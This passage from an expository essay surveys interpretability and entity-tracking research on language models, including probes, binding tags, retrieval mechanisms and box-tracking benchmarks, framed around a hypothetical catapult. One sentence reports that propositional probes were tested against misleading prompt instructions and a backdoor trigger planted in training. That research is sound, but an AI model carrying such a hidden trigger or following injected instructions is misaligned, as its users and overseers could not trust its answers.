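where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see whether the model had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it further on examples of the forces and looked at what it predicted for the rest. With 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, its other predictions were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. For one sample of systems, the program found

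F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)).

Five samples gave five different formulas, three of which did not include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

The model had to infer both masses in Newton's formula from a list of positions. The planet's mass was hard to infer because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a heavy sun. The comparison model did not have to infer either mass. This difference could explain some of the errors in the strength of the force, but not the missing distance, which anyone can calculate from the positions.

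The same researchers ran a related test on Othello. They labelled every board 0 or 1 at random, trained a model further on a small number of games with these labels, and looked at how it labelled other games. If the model bases its labels on the board, it should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.703 on this, almost exactly the same as an untrained one. It scored 0.624 at giving different boards different labels, which was worse than the untrained one's 0.843.

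Models tended to err by treating two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one model to write out the whole board, the board it wrote was often wrong in ways that didn't change which moves were legal.

These findings are compatible with the successful edits, because a model can use a record of the board to choose its moves without using it to learn a different task. A language model might treat catapults similarly. If the next sentence is usually the same whether there are 40 or 50 kilograms of stones, a model can predict text well while hardly distinguishing the two weights. The difference would matter only when A asked how to throw the coconut farther.

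*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the orbit model failed, which it says the earlier work left unclear. It argues that a transformer's inductive biases, its built-in preferences for some solutions over others, guide which world model it learns. If so, the orbit result applies to one way of training a transformer, and a transformer trained on prediction might learn Newton's law under different conditions.

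### How the toy worlds differ from the catapult

| World | Kinds of object | Rules | Continuous quantities | What the text contains | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | discs of two colours | the same in every game | none | moves | games and impossible boards |
| Chess | six pieces in two colours | the same in every game | none | moves | games |
| Robot | robot, markers, obstacles | the same in every program | none | grids and commands | grids and programs |
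| Streets | intersections and streets | one fixed map | street lengths, never stated | start, destination and turns | pairs of places, detours |
| Orbits | suns and planets | one law of force | positions, speeds, masses | positions | solar systems, questions about force |
| Catapult | anything on the island | the laws of physics, with different ones relevant to each design | weights, lengths, forces | sentences about parts | the device |

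**Object types.** The chess experiments narrowed this gap a little, since each square has 13 possible contents instead of Othello's three, and the probes remained about as accurate. But a bishop always moves in the same way, and does so in millions of games. A rope can tie, pull, stretch, fray or burn, and which of these matters depends on what A does with it. A language model has to learn about ropes from texts on other subjects and apply that knowledge to the catapult, and none of these experiments tested anything similar.

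The laws of physics are as fixed as the rules of chess, but every few games a chess model trains on use all the rules. A model reading about the catapult has to select which physical laws are relevant. The law of the lever matters in every version of A's device, while friction matters only if the pivot is rough, and the weight of the base only if the frame might tip over. Later toy studies have done little to reduce this difference between chess and the catapult.

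**Continuous quantities.** The orbit experiment did address this gap, and the result was unfavourable. The catapult needs much less precision than an orbit, because 20 is clearly more than 4 and nobody has to predict the coconut's landing place to the metre. But a model still needs to know to multiply each mass by its distance from the pivot, and the orbit model failed to find this sort of relationship even though its predictions were nearly perfect.

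**Described events.** Writing "C5" in an Othello game is the same as making the move, whereas A's sentences only describe her device. She can mention the parts in any order, leave out what she thinks is obvious or write "it" when she could mean the rope or the arm. The robot study is closer to her case because its grids describe a situation, but they list every square in a fixed order and leave out only the number of markers under the robot. Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on sentences, using puzzles about three people in three seats with statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of statements left the same seatings possible, it was consistent about which further statements could be true in only 21 percent of cases. GPT-4 is an old model, and a case counted as a failure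 if even one of five questions showed an inconsistency.

**Novelty.** The toy studies most resemble the catapult case in the novelty of their tests. Their models handled unseen games and impossible boards, and the robot model's tests included programs shorter than any in its training data. The catapult is likewise a new arrangement of familiar things. The toy models did badly on new kinds of question, such as a question about force for a model that had only predicted positions. "What would improve it?" might be a new kind of question for a language model. But each toy model was trained on a single task, whereas ordinary text contains many different questions about ropes, weights and levers, often with answers.

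## Object states found inside models trained on ordinary text

In 2021, Li and colleagues looked for object states inside BART and T5, in the study that left the coconut catapult as an open question. Both models learned from web pages, news and books rather than games or street maps, so most of what they represent about objects comes from text that people wrote for other purposes. Later studies examine much larger models and focus on binding, or keeping track of which property or relation belongs to which object.

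### Beakers and rooms

The 2021 study used two kinds of text. Texts from a dataset called Alchemy list the contents of seven beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green" and so on), then give human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other texts are transcripts from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games. Each transcript describes a room, then gives a player's commands and the game's replies. Some facts about the game, such as whether a door is locked, can be unknown because the player may not have looked everywhere.

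Li and colleagues first trained BART and T5 further to predict how these texts continue. They then froze the models' parameters and trained linear probes to read the current state of each object.

To find out what the second beaker contains now, the probe uses the model's vectors for the words that described it at the start. Those words may be out of date, because a later instruction may have emptied the beaker. But the part of BART or T5 that reads the input lets each word draw on later words as well as earlier ones, so the vectors for the opening description can reflect what happened afterwards. The probe gives each possible amount v and colour c a score,

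score(v, c) = e(v, c) · (Wh + b),

and picks the highest. Here h is the average of the vectors for the opening description, and e(v, c) is the model's vector for a sentence such as "the second beaker has 1 red". The probe learns only W and b. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the probe got every fact right. A TextWorld "object" can also be a pair of objects.

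| Model or guess | One beaker | All seven beakers | One TextWorld object | Whole TextWorld situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 without the extra training | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| BART without the extra training | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| Extra training only, no ordinary text | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random parameters | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
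| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

For single beakers, the probe did only modestly better than guessing that nothing changed, a guess that is right 62.7 percent of the time because most beakers stay as they were. The comparison between kinds of training is more informative. A model trained only on the beaker texts did no better than one with random parameters, while T5 with no extra training came within two points of its best score. Most of the information the probe recovered must therefore have come from learning to predict ordinary text.

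The probe did worst on beakers that the instructions had changed. For BART, it was wrong about 44.6 percent of these, compared with 13.3 percent of the unchanged beakers. The error rate rose from 11.3 percent after one instruction to 33.4 percent after four. In nearly two thirds of the errors, the probe labeled the beaker empty.

Some of these mistakes may come from the probe rather than the model. Li and colleagues trained a BART decoder, the part of the model that writes text, to write out the contents of all seven beakers from the same vectors. It got the whole list right 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.6 percent for the linear probe. The decoder scored zero in the same test on a model with random parameters. A decoder can do some of the computation itself, but the zero suggests that it needed something BART had already computed.

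### Emptying two beakers at once

Li and colleagues tested whether the models use this information by combining internal states from two texts. Both texts began with the same list, but one ended with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other with an instruction to drain the second. They ran the model on both texts, then took the vectors from the first and replaced those for the second beaker's opening description with the corresponding vectors from the second text. No text had produced this combination. If the vectors describe the beakers, the combined set should describe both as empty, and the model should stop suggesting that anyone pour from, drain or mix either.

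After the splice, 75.4 percent of T5's continuations were consistent with both beakers being empty. Without it, the figure was 37.9 percent for the first text and 29.1 percent for the second. For BART, the figure was 57.7 percent after the splice, compared with 20.4 percent for the first text and 16.1 percent for the second without it.

T5's continuations were consistent with a single empty beaker 93.0 percent of the time for the first text and 87.2 percent for the second. If the errors are independent, one could reasonably expect at most about 81 percent to be consistent with both beakers being empty, and the splice came close to that.

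The experiment shows that the model stores at least part of a beaker's state with the words for that beaker, and that researchers can replace that part without rewriting everything else. It tested only whether a beaker was empty. A program generated the instructions so that the researchers could check the model's continuations automatically. The experiment did not test whether the model's writing mistakes come from mistakes in its record of the beakers.

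### The chance of getting every object right

T5's scores for one beaker and for all seven fit a simple calculation. If the probe is right about each beaker 75.5 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it should be right about all seven

0.755⁷ ≈ 0.14

of the time. The observed figure was 14.3 percent.

The close match is partly luck. The same calculation predicts 13 percent for BART, but the probe scored 7.6. For T5 and BART without the extra training, it predicts 12 and 8 percent, but the observed scores were 4.3 and 1.1. The guess that nothing changed shows why the calculation tends to be too high. That guess is correct for 62.7 percent of beakers, which would predict about 4 percent for all seven, but it never gets all seven right because an instruction always changes something. A probe that relies too much on the opening list will make its mistakes on the changed beakers,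 and every situation has at least one.

(An appendix to the study gives BART's average as 2.7 wrong beakers out of seven and also as 25 percent, which would be 1.75. The 25 percent agrees with the other results.)

This rough calculation suggests that a probe would rarely get every object right in larger scenes. With 75.5 percent accuracy per object, it would get all eight objects right 11 percent of the time and all sixteen about 1 percent of the time. To get all eight right 90 percent of the time, it would need 98.7 percent accuracy per object.

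Errors about connections add up in the same way. At T5's TextWorld accuracy of 96.9 percent per object or pair, the probe would get all 28 pairs of catapult parts right 41 percent of the time. For a device with sixteen parts, that falls to 2 percent.

But B needs only five of the 28 facts to predict that the coconut will fly: the counterweight, the pivot, the cup and the rope are each joined to the arm, and the coconut is in the cup. At 96.9 percent accuracy per fact, all five would be right 85 percent of the time. A model can still give good advice if it gets the cup's material wrong or adds a harmless knot. BART and T5 are also small models, so these accuracies are better evidence of how errors add up than of what a current model would get right.

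### Which way is the kitchen?

In TextWorld, BART's probe was wrong most often about where places were relative to each other, such as the kitchen being east of the bedroom. It got 11.8 percent of these facts wrong, compared with 6.2 percent of facts about what was on something, 1.2 percent about what was in something, and 0.04 percent about whether something was open. All the games had the same room layout, so the probe could have done better just by memorizing it.

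Li and colleagues suggest that the text gives directions less directly than it gives the locations of objects. "Put key in drawer" gives the key's location in one command. To work out where the kitchen is, a reader has to notice that the player was in the bedroom, typed "go east" and then arrived in the kitchen, possibly with many other actions in between. Representing the coordinates of real cities is easier for a model, because many texts mention the same cities, whereas a newly described room appears in only one.

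A would leave spatial information out of her instructions too. She probably wouldn't mention that the cup ends up high above the base when the arm swings, since anyone who has pictured the device can see it.

### Binding vectors

Suppose A writes that the arm is stiff and the rope is wet. To represent this description, a model must keep track of which property belongs to which object. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this problem in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They gave a model short texts, such as one saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and asked it which city Bob lives in.

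They proposed that the model adds a kind of tag to the vectors, with one tag for the first pair and another for the second:

vector for the kth name = f(name) + b(k)

vector for the kth country = g(country) + c(k)

The vectors f and g encode the name and the country, while b(k) and c(k) are tags that indicate only that the two belong to pair k. To find Bob's city, the model selects the country whose tag matches Bob's.

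Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. They first replaced the vectors for Alice's country with vectors for another country, taken from the same position in a different text. The model then gave the new country's capital for Alice, while its answer for Bob stayed the same. Next they altered the model's information about word positions so that the two names appeared swapped. This made almost no difference to the answers, so the model was not simply pairing words that were close together.

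The most direct test changed only the tags. The researchers estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to the first country's vectors and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the countries' tags. Accuracy fell from 99 percent or more to at most 3 percent, because the model now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the tags on both the names and the countries restored accuracy to at least 97 percent, since the pairs matched again. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

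The tags do not seem to be specific to any one subject. In a test with three people and three countries, tags that the researchers had estimated from texts about coloured shapes gave 71 percent accuracy, compared with 88 percent for tags from the country texts and 33 percent for guessing. A model could therefore use the same tags for a rope and an arm in a device that nobody has described before. Every sufficiently large model that Feng and Steinhardt tried from the LLaMA and Pythia families used such tags, and swapping them worked more reliably in larger models. Bender and Koller's argument is about models like these, which are trained to predict text. However, the researchers found one question-answering format in which the model used a different method to bind things.

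None of these texts had more than three pairs. In a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, accuracy dropped to about 50 percent when the researchers moved two tags close together, because the model could no longer tell them apart. Eight parts would need more tags in the same space, so some might be too close together for the model to distinguish.

### Reading out a list of facts

If tags mark which words belong together, a probe can use them to reconstruct a description. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built such a probe for Tulu-2-13b, a chat model based on Llama 2. Their texts described two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

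The probe first uses four simple classifiers to go through the text word by word and identify names, countries, occupations and foods from the model's vectors. Then, for each country, occupation or food, it chooses the name whose tag matches best. It outputs a list of propositions, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

To compare tags, the researchers had to know which directions in the vectors carry them. They first moved the tags for the two people to a point halfway between them, so that the model could only guess who lived where and was right half the time. They then calculated which small change to a name's vectors, together with which small change to a country's, would most improve the model's answers. If F(x, y) is the probability of a correct answer after a change x to the name and y to the country, the calculation gives the matrix

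H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧ F(x, y),

which measures how much the two changes reinforce each other. Only a few directions in this matrix should matter, and those are the ones that the probe compares. The researchers found them using texts about two people, but the same directions also controlled the pairings in texts about three.

Feng and colleagues trained the classifiers only on sentences from a simple template, but the full probe still worked when GPT-3.5 had rewritten the descriptions as short stories or translated them into Spanish. They scored the probe by how much its list of propositions overlapped with the true list, and its score came within 10 percent of the score from asking the model directly.

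The probe's propositions matched the text better than the model's own answers did in three tests designed to push the model toward wrong answers. The tests used misleading instructions in the prompt, a hidden trigger planted during training, and stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. So a model that gives the wrong answer about where A's rope goes may still represent the knot correctly internally.

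In these descriptions of people, each kind of word has only one relation to a person, so the probe never has to identify the relation. A country is always where someone lives, and a food is always what someone likes to eat. In the catapult, however, the rope and the counterweight are both joined to the arm, but the rope holds it down and the counterweight pulls it. A list containing only "rope, arm" and "counterweight, arm" would omit this difference. Feng and colleagues mention such roles, along with changes of state, as subjects for future work.

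### Finding the right object among twenty

A model also has to retrieve what it has bound. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, describe a method that Nikhil Prakash and colleagues had found in earlier work and named "lookback". Suppose a text puts an apple in Box 0 and a peach in Box 1, and then continues "Box 1 contains the". Four groups of attention heads, the components that pass information from one word's vector to another's, produce the answer:

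1. At the first mention of Box 1, early heads record that its object is the second on the list.
2. At the second mention of Box 1, other heads find the first mention and copy "second" from it.
3. At the final word, "the", a third group picks up "second" from the box number.
4. In later layers, a fourth group goes to the second object on the list and makes "peach" the likely next word.

The information passed along in the middle is a position, not the word "peach". This works well for two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on twenty groups of up to three items each.

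Their experiment is easiest to follow with four groups. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In another, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the vector for the last word of the second text, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the run on the first text. What the model answers then depends on what the vector contains:

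| If the vector contains | The model answers | Because |
|---|---|---|
| a position | jam | Ann was second in the other text, and Joe's jam is second here |
| the name in the question | ale | Ann loves ale here |
| a direct pointer to the answer | pie | pie was the answer in the other text |

Models that read from left to right sometimes need a pointer. In "Tim loves tea", "Tim" comes first, so its vector can't include anything about tea, though the vector for "tea" can include information about Tim. When asked who loves tea, the model can't search for a name that carries "tea", so it first has to find a pointer to Tim. To check that the vector held a pointer rather than the answer, the researchers repeated the test with an answer that did not occur in the first text, "cod", and the model did not say it.

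With twenty groups, position determined the answer almost completely for the first and last groups, but for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. When position misled the model there, it tended to pick a group close to the right one. The name and the pointer made up for much of this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the score that each group i receives as

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | p, σ²) + w_name · [i = n] + w_pointer · [i = r],

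where p, n and r are the groups picked out by position, by name and by pointer. N is a bell curve around p, which is widest for groups in the middle. The brackets equal 1 for the group in question and 0 for all others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, this formula matched the behaviour of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a score of 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating all twenty groups as equally likely.

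Retrieval also weakened when the researchers separated the groups with filler sentences that mentioned no relevant objects. With about 10,000 words or word fragments of filler, Gemma had almost no position information for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the name had less influence too.

Eight parts described in twenty sentences are well within this range. The model may blur the position of the fifth part, but it can look the part up by its distinctive name, "pivot". It would have more trouble if A wrote about three poles and called each of them "the pole". The experiment also used each item in only one group, whereas the catapult's arm is joined to four other parts. A single tag meaning "belongs to pair 3" is not enough for an object that also belongs to pairs 5, 6 and 7.

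### When the contents change

The preferences of the people who love jam and pie stay fixed, but A may tell B to move the rope from one end of the arm to the other. Tang and colleagues studied such changes using text about seven boxes with up to three objects in each. After an opening description, the text describes objects being put into boxes, removed, or moved from one box to another, and it ends with an unfinished sentence about one of the boxes. The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B.

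The researchers tested whether a model updates a record of all the boxes as it reads. They trained one set of linear probes to predict which box each object was in from the vector for the last word. For objects that the text had mentioned, these probes were right less than 30 percent of the time in CodeLlama. A second set predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the last sentence. These probes were right almost 90 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The researchers concluded that the model gathers information about a box once the text names it, rather than keeping a running record of every box.

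The model also seems to gather all the changes to a box's contents at once. The box's earlier contents were not readable in earlier layers than its final contents, as they should be if the model worked through the changes in order. Small transformers trained only on long series of rearrangements do combine the changes layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that language models don't need to do so here because each instruction names the object it moves.

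This seems to contradict the 2021 study, but the models read text differently. BART and T5 could use the later instructions when computing their vectors for a beaker's opening description. CodeLlama reads only from left to right, so later text can't change its vectors for the opening description. A record of all seven boxes would have to be in the vectors for later words. It could also be spread over many words or stored in a form that a linear probe can't read, as the comparison with BART's decoder shows. On their own, the failed probes would be weak evidence that CodeLlama has no such record.

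The stronger evidence comes from texts that describe removing an object from a box. Tang and colleagues found that the model attaches a "remove" tag to the object, which makes it a less likely answer for every box, not just the one it came from. When they erased the tag from the object's vectors, the model went back to listing the object, but erasing similar information from the box's vectors had no effect.

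In the usual version of the test, each object occurs only once, so a model that removes it from everywhere still gives the right answer. The researchers therefore wrote 300 examples of each of three kinds of text where this shortcut should fail. The table shows the percentage of cases where the model wrongly left the object out.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84 | 49 |
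| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56 | 27 |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62 | 1 |

The first kind of text is a questionable test, because a person might assume that the writer had mixed up the boxes and wanted the hat gone. The other two have clear answers. Erasing the tag at a single layer corrected 73 percent of CodeLlama's failures with the two pills and 74 percent of Llama's, which is good evidence that the tag caused those failures. It corrected only 24 percent of CodeLlama's failures with the peach, probably because the model also has to work out which instruction came last.

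Predicting these mistakes from the model's internal activity, before seeing them in its answers, is a harder test than most probing studies attempt. The mistakes also suggest what could go wrong with the catapult. Moving the only rope from one end of the arm to the other is like the case of the peach, which the larger model almost always got right. But A might use one rope to hold down the arm and another to lash the upright to the base, then tell B to take the rope off the arm. A model that applies the removal to every rope would describe a catapult whose upright is about to fall over. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may not make this mistake.

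CodeLlama's vectors also contain a better record, attached to the box, of what has been removed from where, but the model does not seem to use it. This record weakens as the number of changes grows. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason writing out intermediate steps helps, because each step leaves fewer changes to track.

Gathering facts about a box only when a question names it is efficient for questions that name what to look up, such as "What is the rope tied to?" But "What would improve it?" names no part of the catapult, so a model that gathers facts this way would first have to work out that the throw depends on the stones, the arm and the pivot, and then look up each of them.

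## Questions about described scenes and mechanisms

A can't inspect B's internal activity, so she can only describe her device, ask questions and judge the replies. Many researchers test language models the same way, by describing a situation, asking where things are or what will happen next, and counting the correct answers. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) described the literature as still divided over whether language models could keep track of objects.

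### Seven boxes

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, first reanalysed the beaker experiment of Li and colleagues. In 62.7 percent of cases the beaker's contents had not changed, and in another 24.9 percent a beaker that had contained liquid ended up empty. A reader can often tell that a beaker is empty from one instruction, such as "Drain the fourth beaker", without knowing what was in it. The linear probe was right in 86.8 percent of cases across both these groups of easy cases. In the remaining 12.4 percent of cases, where the answer requires combining the opening description with later events, it was right only 3.1 percent of the time.

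The probe's overall score of about 75 percent is therefore very weak evidence that BART and T5 kept track of anything over several steps. The decoder's lists of all seven beakers are better evidence.

Kim and Schuster then designed the seven-box task that Tang and colleagues later adapted. A program chooses the objects from 100 everyday nouns and generates 12 operations. The model has to state the boxes' contents after each operation, and an answer counts only if it lists exactly the right objects.

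Remembering similar texts would not help a model much, because nothing in ordinary writing suggests that a brain belongs in Box 4 rather than Box 5, and no instruction empties a box without naming its contents. Kim and Schuster also made sure that no test text matched a training text in how many objects each box held at the start, so a model couldn't reuse an old answer with new nouns.

GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and Flan-T5 (a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions) mostly repeated the opening description. Only a GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, consistently beat random guessing among the objects the text had mentioned with the box. After seven changes to the same box, it still listed the contents correctly more than a quarter of the time.

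That model lost only a little accuracy when the worked examples in its prompt used almost entirely different words from the test. It had more trouble with instructions that relied on context, such as one that said to move the contents of Box 1 but didn't name them. Its accuracy on texts with such instructions quickly approached that of random guessing as the changes added up. A's messages would contain many instructions like this, because she would expect B to remember what she had already said.

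Tang and colleagues report the accuracy of two later models by the number of changes to the box in question. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

| Changes to the box | CodeLlama-13B, two worked examples | Llama-3.1-70B, no examples | Llama-3.1-70B, two worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 28.8% | 91.3% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 56.3% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 26.5% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 9.3% | 43.3% | 65.5% |
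| 5 | 8.4% | 29.8% | 69.4% |
| 6 | 8.8% | 49.7% | 67.4% |
| 7 | 6.9% | 26.4% | 57.3% |

Two worked examples more than tripled Llama's accuracy after one change, so poor tracking can't be the main reason for the low scores without them. Without examples, the text ends at "Box 1 contains the", which leaves no natural way to say that the box is empty. Tang and colleagues attribute a large share of CodeLlama's errors in this format to empty boxes.

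Even with the examples, Llama's accuracy was 34 points lower after seven changes than after one. A would rarely change the same part of her catapult seven times, so the results for fewer changes, at the top of the table, are more relevant to her.

### Does tracking depend on code?

All the GPT-3.5 models that Kim and Schuster tested, including one not trained on human feedback, did better than the GPT-3 models. The GPT-3.5 models had all been trained on a large amount of computer code. Kim and Schuster suggest that models may learn tracking more directly from code than from ordinary text, because writing correct code requires keeping track of the values of variables.

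Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested this idea by comparing models with copies that had extra training on code. In the Llama 2 family, the extra training clearly helped models with 13 and 70 billion parameters but made little difference at 7 billion. It did help a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which was trained on four times as much extra code. Extra training on mathematics did not consistently help. The best model overall, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama with instruction training, correctly gave the contents of 64.9 percent of the boxes whose contents had changed at least once.

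These comparisons also show why a single overall score is misleading. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama was right about 97.9 percent of the boxes that no operation had touched, but only 4.3 percent of the others.

The results on code could support Bender and Koller. They conceded that code with unit tests contains more than form, so if only models trained on code could track objects, ordinary text might lack something a learner needs. But nobody has shown that the tests are the part of the code that helps. Kim and Schuster also found that T5, which was trained mostly on ordinary text, could learn the box task almost perfectly with extra training on it. A copy of T5 that started from random parameters and got the same extra training almost always answered that the box was empty. T5 had evidently learned something from ordinary text that it could use for tracking.

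### Stories and human readers

The box task may also have made code look more important than it is. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) objects that following a list of operations on numbered boxes is more like running a program than reading. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short stories in which people carry objects from place to place, and asked where a particular object ended up. The simplest stories had one object and one place, and the hardest had four of each.

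They also tested people, which few studies of this kind do. The 48 participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. On average, they were right 75.3 percent of the time when they wrote the location and 79.3 percent when they chose it. Accuracy on written answers fell from 87.2 percent on the simplest stories to 65.0 percent on stories with three objects and three places. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both with about 70 billion parameters, were almost always right at every level.

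The researchers checked whether smaller models gave the correct ending of a sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. The accuracy of the Pythia models, which do not specialise in code, rose from 53.5 percent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 percent at 12 billion. The model with 410 million parameters matched the human participants, although GPT-3, with more than 400 times as many, had failed the box task.

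Part of this difference must come from the question, because picking the more likely ending is much easier than listing everything in a box. In another family of models, OLMo 2, instruction training raised accuracy on written answers by as much as 52.4 points but did not improve the models' choice of endings. A small model could therefore represent the right location but be unable to state it when asked.

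Accuracy also held up when the stories used invented words for objects, or included objects that made no sense in the setting. This is encouraging for the catapult, since A may well make up names for its parts.

The comparison with people probably favors the models, because the participants worked under time pressure, while a transformer can use any earlier word in the text when it answers. Kim and Schuster argue that a proper comparison would let people reread the description, and say that they themselves had no trouble with the boxes task when they could reread it. B could also keep A's message and reread it.

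### What happens after an action

Moving a book changes little besides the book's location. But when A releases the rope, the stones fall, the arm swings and the coconut leaves the cup, although she acted directly only on the rope. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested the direct effects of actions separately from the changes that follow from them. In one of their examples, a player turns on a tap, and the cup in the sink then fills with water.

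The test used 31 text games about science and everyday life, with about ten objects in a typical situation. GPT-4 received an action and the complete state of the game, including every object's properties, and had to write out the next state. In most versions of the test, it also received the rules. The table shows its best accuracy on steps where something changed.

| What GPT-4 had to predict | With rules | Without rules |
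|---|---|---|
| Direct effects of the action | 77.1% | 70.8% |
| Further changes in the surroundings | 49.7% | 24.4% |
| Both together | 59.9% | 54.1% |

The bottom row is higher than the middle one probably because many actions have a direct effect and no further consequences.

GPT-4 handled most simple yes-or-no properties well. It mainly made mistakes on properties that require arithmetic or knowledge of how things work, such as the temperature of water or the settings of a camera. When it had to predict everything at once, it also tended to leave out further changes that it got right when asked about them alone. So someone wanting help with the catapult might get a better answer by asking first what happens to the rope, and then what happens because the rope is loose.

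Wang and colleagues point out that with 59.9 percent accuracy per step, the chance of getting ten steps in a row right is

0.599¹⁰ ≈ 0.006.

This assumes that errors are independent and that any error spoils the simulation, which is too pessimistic for most purposes. A model could get the temperature of the stones wrong and still correctly predict that the coconut will fly.

The human participants, four of the study's authors, scored 80 percent on a sample of steps from the five games that were hardest for GPT-4. In a game about clean energy, they were right only half the time. The sample was meant to contain equal numbers of steps that GPT-4 had got right and wrong, so it can't show how large the gap between people and GPT-4 is overall.

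GPT-4 had no special training for these games. *From Word to World* (2025) reports more success with models trained on examples of how a text environment responds to actions. With enough training, these models kept a consistent record of the environment over long interactions. Their performance depended on the environment's complexity and how much of its behaviour the examples covered. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) treats the two results as complementary. It describes models without such training as unreliable simulators, but its source for this is the study of GPT-4, which is now an old model.

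Coverage is a difficult condition for the catapult, because no training set can contain a device that A has only just invented.

*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) objects that many scores for these simulations measure how closely the predicted text matches the true text. A close match doesn't guarantee that someone relying on the prediction would make the right decision. If a model writes that the arm stays down after release when it actually swings up, most of its words may be correct, but relying on the prediction would put A in the wrong place.

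### Long series of steps

A model can also know how to do every step and still fail because there are many of them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it has an even chance of getting through

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps without a mistake. For an accuracy of 99 percent, H is about 69, and for 99.9 percent it is about 693. An improvement that hardly shows on a short test can thus make a model reliable for ten times as long.

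The experiment removes every difficulty except length. The model gets a list that pairs common words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But among those that had to answer directly, even the best, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

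The models also became less accurate with each turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of the conversation. The more errors they planted, the more mistakes the models made later. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not. If a model in B's place once gave A the wrong answer about which end of the arm the rope was on, it might be more likely to make further mistakes, unless it worked through the description again before each reply.

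Sinha and colleagues then measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, could not manage more than six. Models that reason first did much better:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
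| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

The theoretical limits on tracking swaps don't apply to adding numbers, so they don't explain the failures. The successes don't show that a model can track a scene, because only one number changes in this task, whereas the catapult has eight parts that affect one another. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on the task is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world.

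### Models of 2026, with and without reasoning

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how much 33 models could track. Reasoning before answering improved tracking in 12 of the 13 models that can answer with or without it. In the median case, it multiplied the amount a model could track by 4.6, though this estimate is rough, with an interval from 2.5 to 59. Reasoning made almost no difference to how far the same models could count, so it doesn't improve every ability.

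When models answered without reasoning, their tracking capacity correlated only weakly (0.18) with an overall index of capability. A newer chatbot that does better on most tests may therefore be no better than its predecessor at saying immediately where A's rope is.

Long inputs are still a problem in 2026. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* found no model, open or commercial, that could robustly track values that change relative to themselves, such as the orientation of a frame that someone keeps giving a quarter turn. Memory should not be the obstacle. *LEAPS* (2026), a set of tests that includes swapping cups, notes that an efficient reader needs only a fixed amount of memory for such tasks, however long they go on. Likewise, a list of eight parts and their connections would still be enough to describe the catapult after A had changed it a thousand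 times.

### Pulleys drawn in code

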